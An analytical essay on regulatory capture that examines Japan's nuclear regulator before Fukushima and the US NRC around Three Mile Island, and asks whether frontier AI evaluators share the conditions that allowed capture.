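# Do frontier AI evaluators share the features that let nuclear regulators be captured?

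## Regulatory capture, its six conditions, and who tests frontier AI

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry repeatedly steers its regulator's decisions away from the public interest and towards its own. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, quotes his view that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". Stigler was thinking mostly of firms that use rules to shut out competitors, for example by getting a state to license a trade. In recent decades, complaints have more often been about weakened or unenforced rules, which save the industry money. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this corrosive capture, and it is what people usually mean by capture when the subject is safety.

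Some of the best-known accusations of regulatory capture concern nuclear power. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the official inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima accident used the term "regulatory capture" to describe the relationship between Japan's nuclear regulator and the plant's operator. Critics of nuclear regulators have blamed where the agencies sat in government, who worked for them, and how much they could see for themselves. Some of these features also appear among the new bodies that have begun testing the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities over the past few years. It is fairly easy to check whether a feature is present, but much harder to find out whether it has biased any finding or decision, and accusers often skip that second step.

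### Failures that look like capture

A regulator can fail without being captured. Brookings' *Preventing Nuclear Meltdown*, an opinion article from shortly after Fukushima, distinguishes three types of regulatory failure. An agency may lack the money and staff to monitor its industry, it may have enough of both but do the job badly because of poor management or outdated science, or the industry may have captured it.

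An agency may leave a pipe uninspected for years because it has too few inspectors, doesn't understand the corrosion, or prefers not to trouble the operator, and these causes are hard to tell apart from outside. The remedies differ, though. A bigger budget won't fix an agency that already has the staff and knowledge but uses them on the industry's behalf. Brookings saw no sign that either the Japanese or the American nuclear regulator was short of resources, and found some mixture of mismanagement and capture in both countries.

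Weak expertise does not fit neatly into this scheme because it is both a separate failure and a possible cause of capture. An agency that cannot check a company's analysis may end up adopting it.

### Material and cultural capture

Traditional theories attribute capture to self-interest, and this form is called material capture. An official may go easy on a company that might hire her later, an agency may depend on fees from the firms it supervises, or a firm may give money to legislators who then pressure the agency. Firms can also use threats.

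In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), law professor James Kwak thought the material account was incomplete. He wanted to explain why US bank regulators gave banks most of what they asked for in the two decades before the 2007–2009 crisis. Many people moved between the agencies and the banks, which fits the material account, but many officials also seem to have sincerely believed that free financial markets were good for the public. Kwak proposed three channels through which an industry can shape such beliefs without a bribe, threat or promised job, and he called the result cultural capture.

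One channel is identity. People trust those they see as members of their own group. In one experiment that Kwak cites, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though the army had assigned the platoons at random. He also recounts that when staff from the new US consumer finance bureau visited a large bank in 2010, a bank executive mistook an employee of the bank's existing regulator for one of the visitors. The employee corrected him by saying, "No, I'm one of you."

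Status can also influence regulators. In a bargaining experiment, players offered more money to people who had been labeled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the experimenters had in effect assigned the label at random. Finance had wealth, glamour and Nobel laureates. Regulators who could not follow the mathematics of the banks' new risk models had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew to be crude and a new theory backed by famous economists.

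Relationships also matter, because people care what those they meet regularly think of them. A study of supermarket cashiers found that a cashier's speed depended on the speed of the colleagues sitting behind her, who could watch her work, but only if their shifts overlapped enough for them to meet often. Regulators may also want to avoid quarrels at work.

Most of the experiments involve small sums. They show that the mechanisms exist, but how much they influence an official who has rules to follow and a boss is a guess. Kwak expects that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, since anyone's beliefs have several possible explanations, and he conceded this problem of identification in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). He suggests that the influence should be stronger when regulators and industry people resemble each other and move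 in the same circles, when the industry has high status and a social purpose that a regulator can admire, and when the issues are so technical that officials rely on people they trust.

### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss complain that people see capture behind every disaster and seldom check. They ask anyone who claims it to do three things.

Anyone who claims capture must first say what the public interest was, specifically enough to be proved wrong. This can be hard. In the 1990s the US regulator of national banks classed late fees on credit cards as interest, which freed Citibank from California's limits on such fees. Kwak is critical of the policy, which looks like a favour to the bank, but allows that sparing banks from fifty sets of state rules might have made credit cheaper. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests taking the public interest from the statutes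 that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld.

The next condition is that policy shifts away from that public interest and towards what the industry wanted. A bad outcome alone does not meet this condition, because a reasonable decision can turn out badly.

Finally, the claimant must show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Most accusers don't address this. Often they offer a motive instead, or point out that the industry benefited, but Carpenter and Moss accept neither. An industry can benefit from a regulator's mistake, from coincidence, or from a rule that also serves the public.

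In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created a federal railroad commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision, though that supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and predicted that over time its commissioners would increasingly take the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted his letter for decades as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested observer predicted. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, the abolished US agency that controlled entry to the airline business, the case closest to meeting all their requirements, but even there they find industry intent and action hard to prove.

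They admit that such strict requirements may cause them to miss real cases. The problem is worse for cultural capture, because they apply the same requirements to it. A change in the intellectual climate counts only if firms deliberately worked to produce it for their own benefit and it harmed the public. Since Kwak also admits that his mechanisms can rarely be isolated, almost nobody will ever demonstrate cultural capture in this strict sense. Under this definition, a regulator who came to share the industry's assumptions without any push from the industry is not captured, though the public may be no better protected.

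Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off scrapping the arrangement or replacing it entirely. They suspect weak capture is common. So evidence that industry has some influence over an overseer is not by itself a reason to do without the overseer.

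An agency's structure can reveal a motive and an opportunity for capture, but it cannot prove that capture occurred. A regulator in the ministry that promotes its industry has a reason to be lenient, and companies that hire former inspectors have a way to reward leniency. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, compare such evidence to a quarrel between a father and son shortly before the father's murder, which is a good reason to investigate the son but not grounds for convicting him. Counting the decisions that pleased the industry does not prove capture either because, as they note, the industry and the public may have wanted the same thing on those questions.

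### The six conditions

Six features recur in criticism of nuclear regulators, and they are the ones to look for in AI evaluators.

- Access dependence: the overseer can see only the systems and data that the company chooses to show. In 2002, Brookings recounts, four Japanese nuclear companies admitted hiding evidence of cracks from the regulator.
- Staff exchange: people move between the overseer and the companies, in either direction. Senior Japanese officials often retired into jobs in the industry they had overseen.
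- Expertise gap: the company understands its technology better than the overseer does and can out-argue it. Japan's regulator left much of the work of assessing risks to the plant operators themselves.
- Promotional home: the overseer sits inside a ministry or department whose task is also to make the industry grow. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to promote civilian nuclear power and protect the public from it, and a history by its successor, the NRC (Nuclear Regulatory Commission), calls its competing roles in many respects incompatible.
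- Voluntary testing: testing happens because the company agrees to it, and the company can decline or withdraw. The nuclear parallel is loose. Japan's regulator did issue voluntary guidelines where it could have written binding rules, but no operator could opt out of licensing.
- Shared worldview: overseer and overseen hold the same assumptions about which risks matter and what counts as safe enough. The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island for the US president, wrote that the belief in the plants' safety "grew into a conviction", and thought this explained why nobody had taken steps that could have prevented the accident.

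Nobody has shown that these features cause capture. Inquiries work backwards from an accident and do not examine regulators elsewhere that had the same features and did their job well. Removing a feature on paper also may not end its influence. Congress took the job of promoting nuclear power away from the American regulator in 1974, yet the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* quotes a serving commissioner who still thought the agency "fundamentally geared" to nurturing the industry.

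### Who tests frontier AI, and what a test produces

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An evaluator is any body outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) defines AI evaluation as the empirical assessment of models and systems to establish their capabilities, risks and safety properties. Testers may score a model on a fixed set of tasks, or they may try to get it to do what its developer has trained it to refuse. Some work on one field at a time, for instance by testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

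Some evaluators are AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and may go by other names. According to CEPA, a policy think tank, ten founding members, including the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya, formed an international network of these institutes in 2024, and Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes of their own. CEPA also notes that the institutes can draw on national security information that developers lack. The expertise gap therefore does not entirely favour the companies.

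Other evaluators are nonprofits. The best known, METR, tests what models can do on their own. Tech Policy Press reports that METR gets access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, and computing credits from the laboratories it works with. It also reports that groups without such relationships often cannot get full access.

Developers also hire auditors. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded assessment, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, and Anthropic brought in the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation practice. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes these deals and the new, related state laws. Several of the laws concern independent verification organisations (IVOs), private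 bodies that a state licenses or designates to check AI developers or systems against set criteria. California created a designation scheme for IVOs in September 2026 but does not require developers to use one. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028.

Unlike most of the other evaluators, the EU AI Office has a law to enforce. It is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

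A test produces findings about one version of one model under particular conditions. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should not carry over to a new version, or even to a new use of the same version, without reassessment. Since the leading laboratories release a model roughly every two months, findings quickly become outdated. They also want an IVO's findings to be "evidence, not verdicts", for regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to act on. They propose this as a design principle for future bodies, but it is also a fair description of most AI evaluation today.

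### What there is to capture when nobody approves anything

A company may not run a nuclear reactor until a regulator has accepted its safety case. A lenient regulator can therefore favour the company by granting a licence, dropping a demand for a costly modification or extending a deadline. Most AI evaluators have no comparable favours to offer, because they cannot stop a release. In most places, a developer may release a model that no outsider has tested. Even the EU AI Office does not license models before they go on sale.

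Developers may still have reason to capture such bodies, as Olney's letter suggests. He valued the railroad commission because its existence reassured the public while barely constraining the railroads. A developer gains something similar when it can say outsiders have tested its model, and gains more if the outsiders are respected and their report is mild.

The findings are the most obvious thing to influence, since the same test results can support a calm summary or an alarming one. Publication matters as much, because a severe finding that stays confidential puts no pressure on anyone. Kalkar and colleagues report that disagreements over publishing have already arisen around the embedded assessments. Scope may be the easiest to influence without detection. It includes which model the evaluator sees, for how many days, with how much information about the model's inner workings, and which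 dangers the evaluator looks for. According to Kalkar and colleagues, frontier developers largely control all of this at present. Evaluators also need the developers' knowledge, because most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models (Fortune, 2026).

Of the things companies could gain by capturing evaluators, influence over standards would take the longest. Legislators have few settled criteria for writing AI rules, so current testing practices could well become legal requirements. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), treat this as an indirect channel of capture, in which companies influence a go-between, such as a think tank or a private regulator, that then influences policy. They count it as capture only if the resulting policy is against the public interest. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which proposes letting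 licensed private regulators compete for AI companies' business, acknowledges a more direct risk, that regulators who sell services to the companies may help them cheat on the government's goals.

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most did not think that US policy on such models was captured, though many worried about the amount of industry influence. Most also feared weak rules more than rules that shut out competitors. These interviews are useful only as a baseline, because they concerned policy as a whole and predate both the embedded assessments and the state laws on IVOs.

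Carpenter and Moss wrote their requirements for regulators, but they apply to evaluators with small changes. The public interest can be defined by the evaluator's legal mandate or its published purpose. A shift away from that interest would be a softened finding, a delayed report or a line of testing that the evaluator quietly dropped. Someone would still have to show that a developer intended this and acted to bring it about. Evidence of that intent and action will probably be scarcer than it was for nuclear power, where licensing decisions leave a public record and accidents lead to inquiries with the power to question witnesses.

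Carpenter and Moss's test would miss some distortion. Adan and colleagues cite earlier work by Meredith Whittaker on how people who study AI with industry-controlled resources feel pressure to avoid findings that could cost them future access, even when nobody at the company has asked them to. If an evaluator softens a finding for that reason, the developer has done nothing, so the test would not count it as capture.

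## Japan's nuclear regulator before the Fukushima accident

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in north-eastern Japan, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its emergency generators and much of its electrical equipment. The crew could no longer cool the reactors properly, and three reactor cores were seriously damaged. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the plant, and the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was responsible for supervising it.

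Four inquiries reported on the accident within sixteen months, so NISA's dealings with the nuclear industry are unusually well documented. Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up one of them, NAIIC. *The official report of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) called the relationship a "typical example" of regulatory capture. The Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, which the cabinet appointed, covered much of the same history in more technical detail, but *Lessons From Fukushima* (Lukner and Sakaki, 2013) points out that it left collusion out of its explanation.

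### The agency and the ministry

A government reorganisation in 2001 created the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), wrote safety guidelines. The NSC was not part of METI, but it began within an agency that the government had founded in the 1950s to help promote the industry, according to *Examining Regulatory Capture* (Kurokawa and Ninomiya, 2018). Kiyoshi Kurokawa had chaired NAIIC, the parliamentary inquiry into the accident.

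The utilities had far more money and technical knowledge than either body. A private think tank's inquiry, summarised by Lukner and Sakaki, blamed the gap in knowledge partly on the Japanese civil service's preference for generalists, who change jobs too often to become experts. Brookings had seen no sign that NISA was short of resources, but an agency can have a reasonable budget and still know much less about a reactor than the company that runs it.

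Some officials could also expect a second career in the industry. In amakudari, literally "descent from heaven", companies and other organisations hire retired bureaucrats. Toru Ishida, who headed METI's energy agency until 2010, became an adviser to TEPCO in January 2011 and resigned after the accident. But he came from the part of METI that promoted nuclear power, not from NISA. Kato, writing about a later scandal over university jobs for education ministry officials, attributes amakudari to powerful incentives that only administrative and labour-market reforms would remove.

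### The tsunami warnings

When TEPCO got permission to build Fukushima Daiichi, between 1966 and 1972, the design assumed a tsunami of about 3.1 metres. The emergency seawater pumps stood 4 metres above sea level, and the reactor and turbine buildings stood at 10 metres. A wave higher than 4 metres would cut off the plant's seawater cooling, and one higher than 10 metres would also disable the emergency generators and batteries.

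In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for estimating tsunami heights, based partly on the power companies' own research. The method gave a height of 5.7 metres for Fukushima Daiichi, and TEPCO raised the pumps. It relied on tsunamis with good written records, so it covered only the last three or four centuries. TEPCO sent its results to NISA that March, and the Investigation Committee found that NISA gave no specific instructions in reply. According to NAIIC, NISA had accepted the method as a standard without examining whether it was valid. NAIIC also thought the power companies had been improperly involved in drawing it up.

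NISA knew by 2006 that a 14-metre wave could flood the turbine buildings at Fukushima and disable the power equipment. It had held a study session with several utilities after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, and a paper from August 2006 recorded the finding. NISA officials disclosed this in 2012, as reported in The Japan Times' *NISA, Tepco knew in '06 of Fukushima tsunami threat* (2012). The passage did not estimate how likely such a wave was.

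A month later the NSC issued a new guide to earthquake design, which also covered tsunamis, and NISA told operators to assess their existing plants against it by June 2009. TEPCO filed an interim report on one reactor for this exercise, known as the back-check, in March 2008. NISA accepted the report the next year, although it covered only the reactor building and seven of the many important pieces of safety equipment. TEPCO had left tsunami safety for the final report, which it then decided internally to put off until January 2016. NISA went along with the delay. Its legal position was weak because Japan had no system for making operators bring old plants up to new standards, but it could at least have pressed for the assessment it had ordered.

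In 2008 TEPCO calculated a tsunami of more than 15 metres by assuming that a large earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast, as a government research body had suggested in 2002. Its model of the Jogan tsunami of 869 gave a height of more than 9 metres. TEPCO later defended its inaction by calling these calculations hypothetical, and pointed out that it had referred the question to the civil engineers' society in June 2009. That same month Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami expert at a government institute, demanded to know why a regulatory panel had not discussed the Jogan tsunami at all. TEPCO took its figures to NISA on 7 March 2011, four days before the accident. The official who had called the meeting remembered it as polite, perfunctory and at most 40 minutes long.

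The science was less settled than this sequence suggests. *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, by the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, reports that the seismologists it interviewed said hardly anyone had expected a magnitude 9 earthquake there. They had disagreed about whether the smaller kind of earthquake that TEPCO modelled could occur off Fukushima. The government's disaster council had left that kind out of its planning in 2006 because none was on record there. TEPCO put the chance of a wave exceeding the design height at about one in 10,000 a year, or roughly 0.4% over forty years. NAIIC considered the calculation biased. The Investigation Committee thought TEPCO should have taken precautions despite the uncertainty, because such a wave would have disabled many safety systems at once.

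Scientific doubt may explain why NISA did not order a higher sea wall. It is a poor explanation for why NISA let TEPCO postpone the back-check by more than six years, because TEPCO would have had to address that doubt in the final report.

### Severe accidents and blackouts

A severe accident is one that goes beyond what a plant's design allows for and badly damages the reactor core. Other countries drew up measures against such accidents after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. In Japan, an NSC panel stated in 1991 that operators should use their own expertise to devise these measures and the authorities need not regulate the details. The ministry in charge at first wanted the measures to cover fires and earthquakes, but the programmes that operators completed in 2002 dealt only with internal causes, such as equipment failure and human error.

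A later change to safety reviews made things worse, though it looks more like mismanagement than capture. In 2002 NISA revealed that TEPCO had falsified inspection records, and in response it made each plant's ten-yearly safety review a legal requirement. But it also stopped receiving operators' severe-accident risk assessments as part of the review and stopped asking outside experts to evaluate them. Inspectors then mainly checked whether operators had followed their procedures. One NISA official told the Investigation Committee that he had worried about losing the chance to examine the content. Shunsuke Kondo, who chaired the panel that advised on the reform, recalled that officials were completely preoccupied with restoring the credibility of regulation.

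In 2007 the International Atomic Energy Agency circulated a draft guide that included earthquakes and floods among the causes of severe accidents. The Japanese officials reviewing it noticed that their own practice differed but did not comment on the difference. An outside expert raised the same gap at an NSC meeting in 2008 and recalled a NISA official replying that it was a long-term challenge. Nobuaki Terasaka, NISA's last director general before the accident, said one reason for the slow pace was that officials had always told nearby residents the plants were safe, and he found it extremely difficult to tell them that some risk remained.

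By 2010 NISA had begun to consider binding rules. NAIIC found that the utilities then lobbied aggressively to slow the process through their association, the Federation of Electric Power Companies. They wanted to avoid costly changes to existing reactors and feared that new rules would help people who were suing them. The accident began on 11 March 2011, a week before the date NISA's team had set for a public discussion of the rules.

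In the 1990s Japan's guideline required a plant to survive the loss of all AC power for only 30 minutes. In about October 1992, officials preparing a report for the NSC sent the operators a questionnaire asking them to explain why 30 minutes was enough. Kansai Electric replied that it could not firmly establish a basis for the figure. TEPCO replied that the limit was fine as long as safety margins did not shrink. The June 1993 report contained reasoning very similar to TEPCO's.

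NAIIC treated what seems to be this same episode as evidence of collusion, and had to use its legal powers to get the documents from NISA. But its summary attributes the request to NISA, which did not exist until 2001. The questionnaire seems to have come from the Science and Technology Agency, which was then the NSC's secretariat. The Investigation Committee called it inappropriate for a regulatory body to ask operators to write such reasoning, but acknowledged that the NSC's working group may still have made its own judgement. The group's conclusion also had some technical support, since studies had found that reactors like TEPCO's could withstand a blackout for about eight hours and the American rule would have required four. But the working group did not discuss blackouts caused by external events, and in 2011 the flood destroyed the batteries of several reactors along with their generators.

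NAIIC's complaint about American security measures is weaker. After the attacks of September 2001, the US regulator ordered its plants to prepare for losing large areas to explosions or fire. NAIIC thought the accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed these measures on and TEPCO had adopted them. But the order was secret, and when NISA officials sought a briefing in 2008, the Americans agreed on condition that they took no notes and made no recording, then refused to give them the text. NISA had less excuse after March 2009, when the US published similar requirements, yet it did not settle on even a step-by-step plan for its own rules until January 2011.

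### How NAIIC reached its verdict

The opposition parties pushed for a parliamentary inquiry because they distrusted the cabinet's inquiry. The Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed while Japan built its reactors, feared that the new government would use that inquiry to blame its predecessors. The law that created the parliamentary commission, NAIIC, let it demand documents and ask the Diet to use its investigative powers. Its ten members included a seismologist, a former chief prosecutor and a science journalist. Between December 2011 and July 2012, they and their staff held more than 900 hours of hearings and interviews with 1,167 people and broadcast nearly all of their formal meetings online.

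The Japanese parliament's Fukushima investigation commission surveyed more than 10,000 evacuated residents and some 2,400 plant workers. The surveys are good evidence about the evacuation and conditions at the plant, but residents could hardly know how the regulator, NISA, negotiated with the utilities. The argument that the utilities had captured NISA rests on the documents and the testimony of officials and company staff.

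NAIIC defined regulatory capture as a situation in which oversight effectively ceases. It argued that NISA, the NSC and the operators shared an interest in keeping the existing reactors running. They had insisted for years that nuclear power was safe, so a strict new rule would have implied that the old plants were not, and might have strengthened lawsuits against them. The regulators therefore asked the operators about their intentions before introducing rules, and the two sides looked for compromises that would not stop any reactors.

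The proposed severe-accident rules come closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's requirements, because NAIIC identified a public need and an industry that opposed meeting it and lobbied against the rules. NAIIC did not establish how much the lobbying delayed them. In the back-check case, TEPCO delayed and NISA allowed it, but there is less evidence of how TEPCO secured NISA's consent. According to International House of Japan (2026), the later criminal investigation and trials showed that TEPCO's managers had put off tsunami measures, but this is stronger evidence about the company's intentions than about NISA's.

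The common interest that NAIIC described also complicates the charge of capture, because a regulator that has called reactors safe for years has its own reasons to avoid admitting otherwise. If leniency arose only from those reasons, Carpenter and Moss would not count it as capture.

### The other inquiries and the argument about culture

The cabinet's committee held almost 800 interviews, mostly in private, and had no legal power to compel anyone to take part. It stressed poor preparation and a "myth of safety" shared by the government and operators, but never explained where that myth came from. The private inquiry traced the myth to the promotion of nuclear power from the 1950s onwards and to the need to find towns willing to host reactors. TEPCO's executives refused to talk to that inquiry. TEPCO's own investigators maintained that nobody could have foreseen so large a tsunami, but within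 months, in October 2012, the company admitted that the accident had been preventable. In December a member of its reform task force accepted NAIIC's criticism of the company's "bad habits", including collusive ties with regulators, as Lukner and Sakaki recount.

TEPCO made these admissions while seeking public approval to restart other reactors, so it had an interest in making them. Still, three of the four inquiries agreed from the start that better preparation could have prevented the accident, and the fourth later agreed. They disagreed mainly about why the preparation was missing. Only NAIIC suspected that the earthquake had damaged vital equipment before the tsunami arrived. NRA, the regulator that replaced NISA, later concluded that flooding had caused the loss of one emergency power system, which NAIIC had found suspicious. This dispute has little bearing on how NISA handled the tsunami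 warnings, but it shows that NAIIC's account is not definitive on every point.

Kurokawa's foreword is the most disputed part of that account. He called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed Japanese habits such as reflexive obedience and reluctance to question authority. He wrote that other Japanese people in the same positions might well have done the same. Gerald Curtis, a political scientist at Columbia University, objected in the Financial Times that if culture explains what people did, nobody has to take responsibility for it.

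Some evidence counts against the cultural explanation. During the accident TEPCO's head office ordered a halt to the injection of seawater into a reactor, and the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, ignored the order. In the United States, where few people would blame a national habit of obedience, the Kemeny Commission had found a similar conviction that nuclear plants were safe. NAIIC's formal conclusions also located the root causes in "organizational and regulatory systems". Kurokawa has stood by his view, and in 2018 he and Ninomiya argued that reform of the rules would not be enough without a change of mindset and an "obligation to dissent". The two explanations can both be partly true, but only the organisational one helps to distinguish NISA from other Japanese agencies.

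### Which conditions mattered

NAIIC linked voluntary arrangements to particular decisions more clearly than it linked any other condition. NISA and the NSC let operators choose their own severe-accident measures, and the resulting equipment was weaker than the equipment for normal operation, which had to meet regulatory standards. NISA also let operators decide when to reinforce their plants against earthquakes, and reactors 1 to 3 at Fukushima Daiichi had received none of the necessary reinforcement by the time of the accident.

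NAIIC wrote that a lack of expertise had "resulted in" capture. NISA's acceptance of the civil engineers' tsunami method without checking it supports this explanation. The blackout questionnaire is also consistent with it, although the questionnaire predates NISA.

The shared belief in safety also affected at least one decision. In 2006 the NSC began to bring its emergency-planning guidelines into line with new international standards, but it did not adopt the standards in substance. It feared that doing so would alarm residents who had repeatedly been assured of safety, and that they would also become alarmed about a project for using plutonium fuel. The NSC was therefore worried partly about what other people believed, as in Terasaka's testimony. Cultural capture in Kwak's sense requires that officials believe their own assurances, and the record does not show how far these officials did.

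Accounts of the accident give METI more prominence than the evidence supports. NAIIC said that NISA's place within a ministry that promoted nuclear power had made the problem worse, but it did not trace the tsunami or severe-accident decisions to any instruction from METI. NAIIC paid even less attention to staff exchange. It recommended restricting where regulators could work after leaving, but did not link any lenient decision to an official's hopes of a later job.

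NISA depended on TEPCO for information, but TEPCO hid falsified records from it before 2002 and took almost three years to hand over its 2008 tsunami calculations. Even so, NISA had known since 2006 that a wave reaching the site could cut off all power, and knew that TEPCO had done nothing about it. With better access, NISA would also have learned how high TEPCO thought the wave might be. Outsiders had less information, because NISA neither published its assessments of the plant's tsunami defences nor kept records of them.

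### The 2012 reform

In June 2012, shortly before NAIIC reported, the Diet passed a law replacing NISA and the NSC with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which opened that September. The Diet must approve its five commissioners, and it belongs to the environment ministry instead of METI. It promised to publish records of its meetings, including those with utilities. From July 2013 it could also make operators bring old reactors up to new standards, a power NISA had lacked during the back-check. The utilities protested that the new standards could cost as much as a trillion yen, and Lukner and Sakaki took the protest as a good early sign. By 2018, Kurokawa was calling the changes cosmetic.

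The law also contained a "no-return rule", which barred the NRA's staff from transferring to the parts of government that promote nuclear power. Under NISA, an official who was strict with the industry might next have had to work for colleagues whose job was to support it. But the law allowed exceptions for compelling reasons during the first five years, while NAIIC wanted the rule applied "without exception". Even without exceptions, the rule would not stop officials from retiring to jobs at the utilities, because it covered only transfers within government.

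## The United States nuclear regulator from before Three Mile Island to 2026

The United States separated nuclear safety from the promotion of nuclear power in 1974, before Japan moved safety out of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Until 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) handled both safety and promotion, and also ran the American nuclear weapons programme. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) history of the period, the AEC put its military and promotional duties first and gradually lost credibility as a regulator as a result.

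Congress abolished the AEC and gave its development and promotion work to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy (DOE). Licensing and safety went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, by the policy analyst Adam Stein, describes how Congress tried to protect the NRC's independence. The president appoints five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may come from one party, and their five-year terms end at different times. The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Only the commissioners can issue a reactor licence.

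### What the Kemeny Commission found

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, which severely damaged the core. The plant contained most of the radiation. The Kemeny Commission was practically certain that fewer than ten people would die of cancer as a result, and thought there might be none.

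The commission blamed the operators' training and the plant's confusing procedures, and also spent much of its six months on the four-year-old NRC. It found that some of the AEC's promotional philosophy persisted among senior NRC officials below the commissioners, and concluded that the agency had "sometimes erred on the side of the industry's convenience".

If a safety problem affected several plants, the NRC could label it "generic" and license each plant without solving it. In 1976 the agency's advisory committee of outside experts asked for more study of possible accidents before the new Three Mile Island reactor began commercial operation. NRC staff classed the request as generic, and the reactor got its licence two years later with the issue still open. The NRC was also reluctant to apply new standards to plants it had already licensed, as NISA was in Japan. Its licensing process encouraged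 this leniency, because the full safety review came only after a company had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars on construction, when a major change would be very expensive.

The best evidence of industry influence concerns control-room instruments. In 1975 the NRC considered requiring more of them to help operators diagnose an accident. A trade association, the Atomic Industrial Forum, objected that the instruments would cover accidents more severe than those the plants had to be designed for, and the Kemeny Commission found that industry opposition delayed the requirement. During the Three Mile Island accident, operators could not see the full range of core temperatures, which added to the confusion. This comes close to the evidence Carpenter and Moss ask for, since the industry acted against a public need and the requirement was delayed. It is less clear that the instruments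 would have been in place by 1979 without the opposition.

Other failures look more like mismanagement. Shortly before the accident, the reactor's main inspector finished an inspection by reading company records and interviewing staff, without examining any equipment. In 1978 another inspector pointed out that operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant, had turned off emergency cooling during an incident the year before. This was essentially the mistake that would wreck Three Mile Island. After about five months without progress with his superiors, he went directly to two commissioners, who met him a week before the accident. The commission described no company trying to silence him, but it did describe offices that barely exchanged information and commissioners who were unsure what their own job was.

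Engineers at the NRC and in the industry had also both concentrated on the worst equipment failures, such as a break in a huge cooling pipe, and assumed that a plant able to survive these needed little analysis of anything smaller. But a large break requires such a fast response that machines must handle it, while a small leak develops slowly and leaves time for people to make mistakes, as happened at Three Mile Island. Splitting the AEC had given the regulator a new name and a narrower mandate but had not changed this assumption. The shared mistake is weak evidence of cultural capture, because the commission did not show that the regulators had got it from the industry.

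The commission wanted to replace the five commissioners with a single administrator from outside the agency, whom the president could dismiss at will. It hoped that a strong manager would bring in new people and change the agency's attitudes. The five-member structure survived, and so did the commissioners' protection against dismissal.

### Inspectors at the plant

The NRC had begun to deal with its dependence on company records in 1978, when it started posting its own inspectors at nuclear plants. Each plant has at least two of these resident inspectors. According to the NRC, they visit control rooms, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees about safety concerns. Federal regulations (FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.50.70 Inspections*) require a plant to give inspectors the same immediate access as its regular employees, once they have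 passed the usual identity and safety checks. The company may not warn its staff that an inspector has arrived. By contrast, embedded assessors at AI companies have employee-like access only through a developer's promise.

An inspector who sees the same people every day for years may come to identify with them, the danger Kwak described. The NRC therefore discourages resident inspectors from socialising with plant employees and requires them to disclose any existing relationships with them. It also limits how long inspectors can stay at one site. The limit was five years when an NRC staff paper (1997) weighed objectivity against experience, as inspectors were leaving the programme in growing numbers. It later rose to seven years at power plants. The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), a manual for inspectors at certain nuclear fuel facilities, raised their limit from seven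 years to ten. To stay objective, those inspectors must now spend at least one week a year inspecting another site.

These numbers are judgements. A shorter limit gives friendships less time to form, but it also removes inspectors just as they have learned how a complicated plant works, which widens the expertise gap.

### The industry's own inspectors

Within months of the accident, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. INPO's leaders later told the NRC that many in the industry had realised they "had equated safety with compliance with regulation". The Kemeny Commission had made the same criticism. It wanted the industry to set and police its own standards, and suggested INPO for the job, but also wanted stricter federal regulation.

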